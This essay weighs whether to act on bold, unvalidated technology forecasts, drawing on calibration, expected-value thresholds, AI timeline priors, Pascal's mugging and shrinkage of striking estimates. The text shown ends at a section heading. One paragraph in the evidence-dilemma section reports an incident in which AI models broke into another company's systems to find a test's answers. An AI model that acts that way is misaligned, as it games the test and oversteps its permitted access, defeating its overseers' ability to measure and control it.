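# Acting on bold technology forecasts before there is evidence for them

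## Bold forecasts, evidence and the decision to act

Forecasts of large technological change usually reach the people who must respond to them well before anyone can check them. When an engineer predicts that a new battery will displace the petrol engine within ten years, or a research group predicts that machines will soon do most office work, governments, firms and households have to decide what, if anything, to do. Waiting until the forecast has clearly come true or failed rules out some responses, but acting at once means spending money and effort on an untested claim. Philosophers, psychologists, meteorologists and, more recently, people who work on AI policy disagree about what a rational person does in this position. Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as how often forecasts of this sort have come true. But some of it arises because "taking a forecast seriously" can mean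 several different things, and it helps to distinguish them before asking who is right.

### Boldness and testing

A forecast is bold if it is far from the base rate or from prevailing opinion. The base rate is how often that kind of event has happened in comparable past cases, which are called the reference class. If one in ten of an industry's prototypes has reached the market, giving the next one an 80% chance is a bold forecast. Giving an 80% chance to something that nearly every specialist rules out is also bold, whatever the base rate.

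An unvalidated forecast is one whose outcome nobody yet knows and whose method has no relevant record of success. A method's good record at forecasting next week's weather, for example, is little evidence that it can forecast the year 2060.

A bold forecast can be validated and a cautious one unvalidated, although the forecasts people quarrel about tend to be both bold and unvalidated. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, describe how the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts produces a set of forecasts for the same day and uses the share in which an event occurs as the probability of that event. Such a system can give a 90% probability of heavy rain where the local base rate is 5%, which is a very bold forecast. The centre regularly scores its forecasts against what happened and against an unskilled reference forecast, so anyone who hears the 90% figure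 can check how reliable the system's earlier probabilities were.

A modest forecast can be as untested as a bold one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, treats three courses for AI up to 2030 as plausible: progress may slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. The least bold forecast is that current rates will continue, but its outcome was just as unknown as the others when the report appeared. A shortage of data or energy could prove it wrong, as could AI systems that speed up AI research. Someone who plans on continuity is therefore also relying on a forecast, and it is fair to ask about that forecast's record.

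The usual advice for a forecaster without a record is to begin with the reference class. *From Nobel Prize to project management* calls this the outside view, which relies on how comparable projects turned out, whereas conventional forecasting looks at the project from within. According to *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, people tend to regard the problem in front of them as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, and their forecasts are overly optimistic because they anchor on their own plans and scenarios. In McKinsey Quarterly, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman illustrates the order of work with the example of guessing a woman's height. The guesser starts from the average for women in her city, then adjusts after learning that her son is the starting center of his school basketball team.

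Kahneman also recalls a colleague who compared their project team with similar teams and made a grim forecast, which turned out spectacularly accurate. Kahneman calls the accuracy "surely a fluke" and does not count it as evidence for the outside view, which he defends on general grounds. That seems right, and one famous success does not validate a bold forecaster's method either. Kahneman's defence also assumes that the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly, which is the hard part with a new technology. A new battery belongs with both laboratory breakthroughs and products that have large investors, and the two classes may have very different base rates.

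### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days they gave a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for other probabilities. A good forecaster needs much more than calibration, though people often speak as if it were enough.

The standard measure of forecast accuracy comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). For a yes-or-no event, f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is the average of (f − o)² over all the forecasts, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score and gives a scale from 0 to 2. The score rewards candour, because someone who believes the chance is 30%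 can expect the best result by saying 30%.

Suppose three technologies are under discussion and exactly one of them arrives. Ann gives each a probability of one third. Bea gives 90% to the one that arrives and 5% to each of the others. Carl gives 90% to one that never arrives and 5% to each of the others.

Ann is perfectly calibrated, because the things to which she gave one third happened one time in three. Her score is (0.44 + 0.11 + 0.11) / 3, or about 0.22. Bea scores 0.005 and Carl 0.57. Ann's forecasts contain no mistake that anyone could point to, and yet a person who wants to know which technology to prepare for learns nothing from her beyond the base rate. (Three forecasts are of course far too few to establish anybody's calibration, but Ann would be no more informative after three thousand of the same kind.)

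Brier showed much the same thing with ten actual forecasts of rain, on a set of occasions when it rained three times. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale, and the actual forecasts scored 0.19. Brier added that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are, because one must also know how often the forecaster ventures away from the middle. The most useful forecasts generally lie near the extremes. Boldness, then, is no fault in itself, and when the base rate lies well away from 0 and 1, as it did for this rain, nobody can earn a very good score without it. (With very rare events it is otherwise: if something happens once in a hundred times, a forecaster who always says 1% already scores about 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1.)

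Carl's forecasts are as bold as Bea's. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather scientists, uses the word "sharpness" for the tendency to predict extreme values, and notes that a sharp forecast can still be wrong. The group defines "skill" as accuracy relative to an unskilled reference, such as the base rate. No one can measure skill until the outcomes are known, so before then Bea and Carl look exactly alike.

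A record of past forecasts also lets people correct new ones. In a longer series of 85 forecasts that Brier examined, it rained on only half of the occasions when the forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, and on 7% of those when they had put it below 20%. These forecasters were badly calibrated but informative, the reverse of Ann, and anyone with their record could adjust their figures. An unvalidated forecast can't be corrected this way because it has no such record behind it.

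### From belief to action

*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes three ways in which a forecast can be good: it can match what the forecaster really thinks, match what happens, or help somebody make a better decision. An honest, accurate forecast may still not help anyone decide what to do. The Joint Working Group gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is very accurate but of little use to anyone.

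A simple example shows the step from belief to action. Suppose that a technology may arrive and do damage. Preparing for it now costs 5 (in millions of dollars, say). If the technology arrives, the loss is 100 without preparation and 40 with it. The total costs are as follows.

| | The technology arrives | It does not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 5 + 40 = 45 | 5 |
| Do not prepare | 100 | 0 |

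Let p be the probability that the technology arrives. The expected cost, which is the sum of the possible costs each multiplied by its probability, is 100p without preparation and 5 + 40p with it. Preparing therefore has the lower expected cost when 60p exceeds 5, or when p is above about 8.3%. This is the action threshold, the probability above which acting has a higher expected value than not acting. At p = 20%, preparing reduces the expected cost by 7, from 20 to 13.

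Palmer and Richardson give the same rule for weather, that precautions are worth taking when the probability of the event exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss. In their version the precaution removes the whole loss, but here it removes only 60 of the 100, so the cost is divided by 60. *Predictability past predictability present* treats the value of a weather forecast as depending on both the information in it and our ability to reduce the harm. If preparing reduced the loss only from 100 to 96, it would not be worth 5 even to someone certain that the technology was coming.

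A person can therefore rationally act on a forecast without believing it. Someone who puts the probability at 20% thinks the technology will probably not arrive, but prepares anyway. Two people who put the probability at 10% and 90% should both prepare, despite their disagreement. But two people who agree on 20% should make different decisions if preparing costs one of them 15, because that person's threshold rises to 25%.

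Informative forecasts are useful in this setting. Suppose that someone faces the same choice about each of the three technologies above. A client of Ann's prepares for all three and pays 15 + 40 = 55. A client of Bea's prepares only for the right one and pays 45. A client of Carl's prepares only for the wrong one and pays 105, far more than if he had ignored Carl and used the base rate. Something similar happens with real forecasts. Palmer and Richardson compared the European centre's probability forecasts of summer rain with its single best forecast, which gives only a yes or no. For users whose precautions were very cheap or very expensive relative to the loss, decisions based on the single forecast were worse than decisions based on the base rate alone.

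A decision about whether to act on a forecast can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is costly action on a forecast that turns out wrong, such as spending 5 in the example on a technology that never comes. A missed warning is failure to act on a forecast that turns out right, which costs 100 in the example, compared with 45 for someone who prepared. It is always possible to avoid one kind of error by making more of the other. The Joint Working Group's invented year of daily rain forecasts has 82 hits, 38 false alarms and 23 misses. Forecasting rain every day would have eliminated the misses but raised the number of false alarms to 260.

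A long list of false alarms does not by itself show that anyone decided badly. If twelve technologies each have a probability exactly at the threshold and one arrives, preparing for all twelve costs 60 and saves 60, so the preparer breaks even despite eleven false alarms. The Joint Working Group accepts the same reasoning for fog at airports, where failing to forecast it is so costly that deliberate over-forecasting may be justified.

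All of this assumes that p is accurate. If a forecaster says 20% and such things happen 2% of the time, each decision to prepare loses 3.8 on average. Weather forecasters have a track record that shows whether their probabilities are accurate. For an unvalidated forecast of a new technology, it is not obvious what justifies using 20% in the calculation, and much of the dispute is about this question.

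A forecast may also promise a benefit, in which case acting on it means adopting or building the technology. Spending 5 on something that brings in 60 if it works is still worthwhile when the probability of success is above the same 8.3%. A false alarm in this case might be a factory that nobody needed. AI has examples of both kinds of forecast, sometimes from the same people. Bengio and colleagues describe the hundreds of billions of dollars that developers have announced for data centres as a bet that computing power will remain important. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic called on the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models. His reasons included incidents that had already happened and harms he thought possible, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the call. Since building and holding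 back are both responses to forecasts, anyone who objects to acting on speculation needs to say which of the two the objection rules out.

### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma" because AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may introduce and entrench measures that are ineffective or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable. Bengio and colleagues do not recommend a particular policy. They trace the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding, such as tests that do not reliably predict how a system will behave once people use it, and to developers knowing things about their systems that outsiders do not. The dilemma is worse because the best systems improve from month to month, while major legislation typically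 takes years.

Waiting risks a missed warning, as in the example. Acting early risks something somewhat worse than the example's false alarm, because preparation always works in the example but may not in practice. If preparation had an even chance of working, it would save 30 on average instead of 60, and the threshold would double to about 16.7%. If it could do harm, the threshold would be higher still.

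The dilemma is older than AI. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Hadfield-Menell (2025) points to the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for "evidence-based policy" served to delay regulation and protect industry. He concludes that too high a standard of evidence leads to the systematic neglect of certain risks. Both cases show the harm that waiting can do. But the warnings were right in both, and estimating how often a demand for evidence leads to the wrong decision would also require counting the warnings that proved wrong.

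Evidence for a bold forecast sometimes arrives after the warning. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview for the launch of the safety report, Bengio said that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Researchers had long warned that loss of control could follow if a system had a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Later in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, Bengio said that all three had come together that summer in a real system. The United Nations scientific panel that he co-chairs used as its main case a July incident in which OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, to look for the answers to a test. People who had urged action before there was evidence had feared this kind of event.

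There are five main positions on what to do before such evidence exists. Some people follow expected value and act whenever their best estimate of p exceeds the threshold, even if nobody has tested the forecast. Others first move a bold forecast's stated probability towards the base rate, and move it further when the forecaster has no track record. A third group would wait for evidence, because they can often still make the decision later with better information. A fourth would act in order to learn, starting with the steps likely to show soonest whether the forecast is right. A fifth looks for plans that turn out tolerably well whether or not the technology arrives, so that nobody has to agree on p.

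## The case for acting on expected value

People who follow expected value treat an untested forecast like any other source of uncertainty. A forecaster's lack of a track record may be a good reason to give the forecast a lower probability, but once they have done that, it gives them no further reason not to act.

### Degrees of belief

The theory behind this position goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey's *Truth and Probability* (written in 1926) and the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Both treat a probability as a person's degree of belief, revealed by that person's choices. In Ramsey's example, a traveller at a crossroads thinks one road is probably right, but could cross the fields to ask someone who knows. If the wrong road would waste 60 minutes and he would spend at most 15 minutes going to ask, he acts as if his chance of being wrong is 15/60,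 or 25%, even if he has never thought of that number. Ramsey added that a person whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

Savage proposed axioms that a rational person's preferences between acts with uncertain results should satisfy. Under one of them, the sure-thing principle, someone who would prefer an act if they knew an event would happen, and also if they knew it would not, should prefer it when they don't know. He proved that anyone who satisfies all the axioms chooses as if they assigned a probability to every event and a utility to every result (a number for how much they value it), and took the act with the highest expected utility. Economists call this subjective expected utility.

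Savage's proof covers single decisions about things that have never happened before, so it applies to a new technology that has no record of frequencies. Even weak evidence can change such a decision. Suppose someone gives the damaging technology in the earlier example a 5% chance of arriving, then reads a report that would be twice as likely to appear if the technology were coming as if it were not. The odds rise from 1:19 to 2:19, which is a probability of about 9.5%. This is above the 8.3% threshold, so preparing now becomes worthwhile. The report does not also have to pass a separate test, such as expert agreement, before anyone may act on it.

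The axioms guarantee consistency but not accuracy, so Carl, the forecaster who was bold and wrong, could satisfy all of them. We can therefore use the theory to decide what to do with a probability of 9.5%, but not to judge whether the starting probability of 5% was sensible.

Maximising expected value is also open to some doubt when one option is much riskier than another. The usual defence is that results average out over many decisions. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people would want the option with the highest expected value to be chosen every time in a long series of decisions. The defence seems weakest for forecasts of catastrophe, because a bad enough result ends the series.

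### Doing nothing is also a bet

Someone who declines to prepare in the earlier example acts as if the technology had less than an 8.3% chance of arriving. Their choice turns out well only if it doesn't arrive, even if they say they are making no forecast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes a similar point about AI. By their estimate, the total mental work that AI systems can do was growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. For business as usual to continue, several separate trends would have to more or less stop, including growth in the size of training runs and in training efficiency. A planner who ignores AI is relying on a forecast that these trends will stop, which is also untested.

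The same reasoning applies to waiting until experts agree. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky grants that the people who discuss when AI might transform the world are few, alike and insular, and that no field of experts studies the question. But he thinks waiting for such a field would be a mistake. He argues that if greenhouse gas emissions had begun to rise only recently and climate science did not yet exist, waiting decades for the science to mature would be a very bad idea. He also argues that a hypothesis nobody takes seriously attracts no serious critics, so promoting it is the best way to discover what is wrong with it. And someone who ignores every claim that lacks a consensus will never be early to an important one. For these reasons, Karnofsky accepts "some risk of self-delusion and insularity."

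His point about critics justifies publishing and arguing, and perhaps funding research, but hardly justifies spending heavily on the assumption that the hypothesis is true. The argument about betting shows that no choice is neutral, but it does not show that the two bets are equally untested. For most announced technologies, the forecast that little will change soon has a long track record. Inaction also does not always imply a low probability estimate. Someone may put the chance at 20% and still do nothing this year, because the available preparations would not work or because they can decide later with better information.

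### How high the burden of proof is

If doing nothing is not a safe default, people still have to decide how sceptical to be of a forecast before they examine it in detail. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), written while he was co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the fullest attempt to answer this question for AI. He defines transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, in particular systems that could automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He gives it more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

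Many people first react to such figures by thinking "that's too wild", as Karnofsky says he did. He suggests that this reaction usually reflects some simple but relevant way of looking at the claim that makes it very improbable. When a founder announces that a startup will be the next Google, for example, the relevant fact is that an enormous number of startups did not become anything like Google. This fact provides a prior, or starting probability, and the burden of proof is the evidence needed to get from that prior to the claim.

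The hardest prior to overcome is the one against this being the most important century. Karnofsky puts the chance that it is at 15–30%. This range roughly follows from his estimates of a two-thirds chance of transformative AI, at least a half chance that humans then soon stop being the main force in world events, and at least a half chance that whatever replaces them can build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. But if humanity lasts between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, a century picked at random has at best a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. Karnofsky argues for the 1 in 1,000 figure because a galaxy-wide civilisation could plausibly begin within the next 1,000 centuries. He admits that his estimate is still about a hundred times higher than this prior. In terms of odds, moving from 1 in 1,000 to 15% takes evidence that is roughly 180 times likelier if the claim is true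 than if it is false.

Karnofsky finds some of this evidence in signs that the present is unusual. The world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history, and it cannot keep growing at the current rate for more than another 80 centuries or so. Programmable computers are less than a century old. These facts do make the present look unusual, but he does not estimate how much of the factor of 180 they account for.

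A less exotic prior comes from how long people have been trying to build such systems. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, when AI research began as a field. This person has learned only how much effort went into the research each year and that nobody has yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human for no more money.

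Davidson begins with a rule from the mathematician Laplace: if all someone knows is that the sun has risen on each of N days, the probability that it will rise tomorrow is (N + 1)/(N + 2). After 64 years of failure to build AGI, the same rule gives a 65/66 chance of failing again the next year. Multiplying the corresponding fractions for the 16 years to the end of 2036 gives about an 80% chance of continued failure, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI. Davidson thinks 20% is too high, because the rule implies that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year. He instead uses a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, based on comparisons with other ambitious technologies. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

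On this model, decades of failure do little to lower the estimated chance of success. If the chance is 1 in 300 in the first year, it falls only to 1 in 364 after 64 years of failure. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must be assuming that, before research began, AGI should have been expected to take hundreds or thousands of years.

Measuring effort in researcher-years instead of calendar years raises the 4% to 8%, and measuring it in computing power raises it to 15%, because Davidson expected both to grow quickly. He combines the three measures, assigns an initial 10% probability to AGI being impossible, and arrives at 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky describes these figures as not much lower than his own, which is fair for 2036. For 2060, going from 13% to 50% requires evidence that is about seven times more likely if AGI is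 coming by then than if it is not. That is a substantial requirement, but much smaller than the factor of 180.

These figures look more precise than they are. Davidson says that he set the weights by intuition, and other inputs he finds plausible give anything from 1% to 18% by 2036. The 8.3% threshold in the earlier example falls within that range. A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the model on the forum LessWrong, objects that the "first trial" has no clear meaning and calls the framework useless. Davidson answers that the trials need not be literally real, because his choice of inputs drives the result and a different framework with similar inputs would give similar figures. This seems right, but it also shows how much depends on the inputs. The model is most useful for countering the argument that AI must be far off because researchers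 have tried for decades without success.

Sceptics can also draw a prior from economic growth. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, while AI of the kind Karnofsky describes might double it every year. He finds the objection reasonable and says it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. He replies that growth has mostly accelerated over thousands of years, so the steady rate of the last two centuries may be the exception. One model that extrapolates from this longer history projects that explosive growth, which he defines as more than 30% a year, will begin between 2043 and 2065. He puts little weight on those dates because the model fits the past imperfectly and cannot fully account for a change as sudden as the industrial revolution. It is also disputed whether the data show continuous acceleration or a few distinct eras. The reply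 weakens the objection but gives little positive reason to expect transformative AI.

Sceptics also say that enthusiasts have always thought human-level AI was imminent. Karnofsky cites a review of past AI forecasts which found that expectations peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about commercial "expert systems" for narrow tasks. If this is correct, there was only one wave of excessive forecasts of human-level AI. A single failed wave is weaker evidence against a new forecast than repeated failures would be, but it does not support the forecast. Karnofsky discloses that his own organisation produced the reports he relies on for the length of AI research, growth and past hype.

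Karnofsky's more general complaint is that some of these objections would apply to anyone who really did live in the most important century. He says we should distrust a way of reasoning that would reliably lead such people to the wrong conclusion. But a way of reasoning also has to work for the far larger number of people who wrongly believe that their cause is supremely important. Karnofsky acknowledges this and sensibly asks readers to consider whether his claim has better arguments and more trustworthy supporters than its rivals, though that comparison still depends on the reader's judgement.

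### Preparation as insurance

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the decision to act often does not depend heavily on the exact probability of a forecast. They use the term "intelligence explosion" for a period in which AI systems do research and produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They think this is more likely than not to happen this century and could begin within ten years, but they accept that progress may slow and that AI may end up mattering only about as much as the internet. They would prepare anyway, because waiting for certainty would leave it too late. Much of the preparation would waste little if it proved unnecessary, and would be enormously valuable otherwise.

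In the earlier example, cutting the cost of preparing from 5 to 0.5 lowers the threshold from 8.3% to 0.83%, so even someone who puts the chance at 2% should prepare. Some of the measures MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind are about this cheap. A developer can promise to introduce certain safeguards if tests reveal a dangerous capability, and until then it pays only for the tests. Governments can train civil servants to use AI tools. Some problems, such as those advanced nanotechnology might cause, can mostly wait.

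Other measures on their list, such as slowing the intelligence explosion through mandatory testing and international agreements, have greater downsides, so the case for them depends more on how likely an explosion is. The comparison with insurance also makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is. Nobody has records of intelligence explosions comparable to an insurer's records of house fires, and the preparations might fail, whereas an insurance policy pays out when a house burns down.

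### Very small probabilities

Larger stakes lower the threshold just as cheaper preparation does. If preparing saved 60 billion in the example instead of 60, it would be worth its cost of 5 even if the forecast had only about a one in 12 billion chance of being right. Many people think the rule fails before this point.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), whose name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates the problem. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay its contents many times over. Pascal refuses because the mugger is less likely to deliver larger sums. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks how likely he is to have them and use them to keep any promise, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal's expected return is now 100 happy days, and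 the money in his wallet is worth one to him, so he hands it over. His mistake, if he made one, was to name a probability that did not shrink as the promise grew.

Some philosophers accept that such gambles can be worth taking. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) considers a donor who can spend $2,000 either on bednets that are certain to save one life or on research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Fanaticism, as Wilkinson defines it, is the view that any nonzero chance of a large enough prize is better than a certain modest benefit. He agrees that this is counterintuitive, but he does not trust our intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in 1,000,000.

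Avoiding fanaticism is harder than it looks. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and cutting the probability by 0.1%. Each swap looks good. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket that gives 10^50,000 years with a probability of less than one in 10^21, and dies that night.

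Someone who accepts each swap but not the whole series must deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Otherwise they must either be "reckless" and accept the last ticket, or "timid" and at some point refuse a vastly larger prize because it is very slightly less likely. The obvious way to be timid is to say that value has an upper limit. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn later showed that Savage's axioms imply such a limit on utility, so the mugging is a problem for people who combine expected value with unlimited value, as many utilitarians do. But Beckstead and Thomas point out that a limit has strange results. If enough good things had happened in remote galaxies long ago, total value would already be near the limit, and relieving the poverty of hundreds of millions of people would matter very little.

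Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, would treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. He says that a person who maximises expected utility in cases like the mugging will very probably end up poor for no benefit. As Wilkinson reports the argument, we live only once and will not face enough such gambles for the rare win to make up for the losses. Wilkinson finds this plausible for choices about one's own life but less so for moral choices, because many people make them and the gambles can average out across all those people.

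Ignoring tiny probabilities also raises technical difficulties. Beckstead and Thomas note that if someone describes the possible outcomes in enough detail, each one has a tiny probability, and ignoring them all would leave nothing to decide about. They offer a version that avoids this by ignoring only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties, but they consider it timid in an especially implausible way. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a more modest rationale, that our evidence is usually too coarse to fix the probability of a very improbable outcome. This fits the mugging well, since nothing Pascal knows supports a probability of one in 10 quadrillion over one a million times smaller.

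### Forecasts held at 5% or 20%

Defenders of acting on bold forecasts often answer that objections about tiny probabilities don't apply to them. Someone who gives an event a 5% or 20% chance does not need astronomical stakes to justify preparing for it, and can agree with Monton about chances of one in a quadrillion while still acting on a chance of 5%. People routinely guard against much smaller risks, and hardly anyone considers this a case of Pascal's mugging. *Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives the examples of pilots, who practise for emergencies they will probably never meet, and of civil engineering, where disasters may occur about once in a million structure-years.

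The answer works only if action has a reasonable chance of making a difference. Suppose that astronomers give an asteroid a 20% chance of hitting the Earth, and a stranger asks for someone's savings to pay for a spell to deflect it. The request is still a mugging even though the catastrophe is quite likely, because the spell would almost certainly fail. Thornley (2026) makes this point in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, where "p(doom)" means the probability of an AI catastrophe. A high probability of catastrophe does not imply that a given person has a high probability of averting it, and Thornley considers that inference too doubtful to leave unstated. He does not think that work on AI safety is a mugging. It is also easier to argue that a government could make a difference than that one donor or researcher could, because a government can change what a whole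 industry does.

The answer also fails if the 5% has no basis. Someone who gives a number under pressure and cannot explain why it is 5% and not 0.05% is not in a much better position than Pascal. A useful check is to replace the 5% with one in a billion and see whether the argument still holds. If it does, the conclusion depends mostly on the size of the stakes and very little on the forecast.

### A budget for a 1% risk

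In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applies expected value to a 1% existential risk from A.I. His main calculation gives no weight to future generations. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, although he does not claim that 4% was the right amount.

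How much to spend also depends on what the money achieves. In the model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction that arrives at the end of a fixed period. If they spend x, the risk is

(1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk if they spend nothing, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and α is how quickly spending removes that share. Jones starts with a risk of 1% and a period of ten years. He assumes that half the risk is removable, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table gives his results when he changes one assumption at a time.

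| Assumption | Best annual spending, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2 |
| Future people count as much as one present-sized population | 29.5 |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 65.1% of the runs it was at least 1% of GDP, which in the US is more than $310 billion a year. In 33.1% it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did too little to reduce it. The 8.1% is an average of budgets that would each be right for someone who knew the true values, which is not quite the same as the best single budget for someone who does not. In an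 interview for Stanford's business school, Jones said he could not say exactly what the right number was, only that it was far bigger than current spending (Gilson, 2026).

The calculation is good evidence that a 1% risk can justify very large spending without appealing to trillions of future lives. It is much weaker evidence about how much to spend on reducing AI risk, because nobody has measured how much risk a given sum would remove. Jones chose 1% as a conservative benchmark. It is below the median answers of 5% or 10% in a survey of AI researchers, but those answers are unvalidated forecasts. If the risk is 0.1% and his other starting assumptions are unchanged, the best amount to spend is zero.

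## The case for discounting bold forecasts

A bold forecast usually comes with a probability, but people who favour discounting think it is a mistake to use that number unadjusted in an expected-value calculation. They argue that a striking forecast is likely to be further from the truth than a modest one made by the same method, so anyone who hears it should move it towards the base rate before using it. Most of them accept the rule about action thresholds but object to the value of p used in it.

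### Why striking forecasts contain more error

Every forecast is part information and part error. An unusually high forecast may reflect unusual facts, upward error, or both. The highest forecasts in a large set will therefore contain more than their share of upward errors, and the outcomes will tend to be closer to the average than the forecasts were. This effect, called regression to the mean, occurs even when nobody exaggerates and every forecaster is as likely to err low as high.

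A formula for the correction appears in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Karnofsky wrote it for the charity evaluator ten years before he made his case about transformative AI, and Dario Amodei, now of Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. Suppose that the true values of some kind of project are spread around an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so that about two-thirds of them lie between −1 and 1. This spread is the prior. A forecaster then puts one project at 5, using a method whose errors have a standard deviation of 2. If both spreads follow the normal, bell-shaped curve, the best estimate is an average of 0 and 5 that weights each figure by one over the square of its standard deviation. The prior gets a weight of 1 and the forecast a weight of 1/4:

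(1 × 0 + 0.25 × 5) / (1 + 0.25) = 1

An estimate of 1 by the same person, using the same method, would shrink to 0.2. Its expected error is therefore 0.8, compared with 4 for the striking forecast.

The forecast of 5 still raises the chance that this project's value is above 2 from about 2.3% to about 13%. That is higher than the 8.3% action threshold in the earlier example, so someone with that threshold who needed to prepare for values above 2 should now prepare, even though the best single estimate is only 1.

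The discount is much larger when the error grows with the claim. GiveWell considers the case of an estimate of X whose error also has a standard deviation of X. With the same prior, the estimate shrinks to X/(X² + 1), which is about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and 0.01 for a claim of 100. This is another answer to Pascal's mugger, since making the promise bigger lowers its expected value. The result depends on assuming that good outcomes follow a normal curve, under which enormous values hardly ever occur.

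The choice of prior matters a lot in ordinary cases too. If the true values had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the same forecast of 5 would shrink only to about 3.5. GiveWell gives the example of a website that ranks beers by averaging each beer's reviews with ten imaginary ones set at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews gets about 4.0, and one with a hundred gets about 4.9. The site offers no formal reason for choosing ten, and Karnofsky recalled that its rankings changed dramatically when it adopted a weaker prior. The site can at least calculate the average rating of a beer, but people disagree about which average to use for a new technology, for the same reasons that reference classes are hard to choose.

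Economic forecasters seem to shrink their estimates too little. Halperin and Mazlish examined average survey forecasts from 89 countries and found that unusually high forecasts were too high and unusually low ones too low, whatever the time horizon. At horizons of two years or more, forecasters also revised their views too much. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) reports a similar result from the economist Marco Del Negro, who studied four decades of American professional forecasts. The forecasters were fairly accurate about the near term but too confident about a year or two ahead. Technology forecasts often look decades ahead, which suggests discounting them more, but nobody can work out how much more from two-year economic forecasts.

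Sometimes a forecast should be made bolder instead of discounted. When many people each estimate the probability of an event, the average of their answers is typically too close to 50%, and moving it towards 0% or 100% makes it more accurate. So a bold forecast that many people reach independently deserves a smaller discount than the same forecast from one person. But forecasts aren't independent when the people making them read the same reports and talk mostly to one another.

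*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, argues that the habit of treating each problem as unique makes people's forecasts too optimistic and their choices too cautious. People are too cautious because they judge each gamble alone and forget that gains on some will offset losses on others. The two biases partly cancel, so a firm that learned to discount its forecasts but remained as averse to risk might turn down projects it should accept.

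### The optimizer's curse

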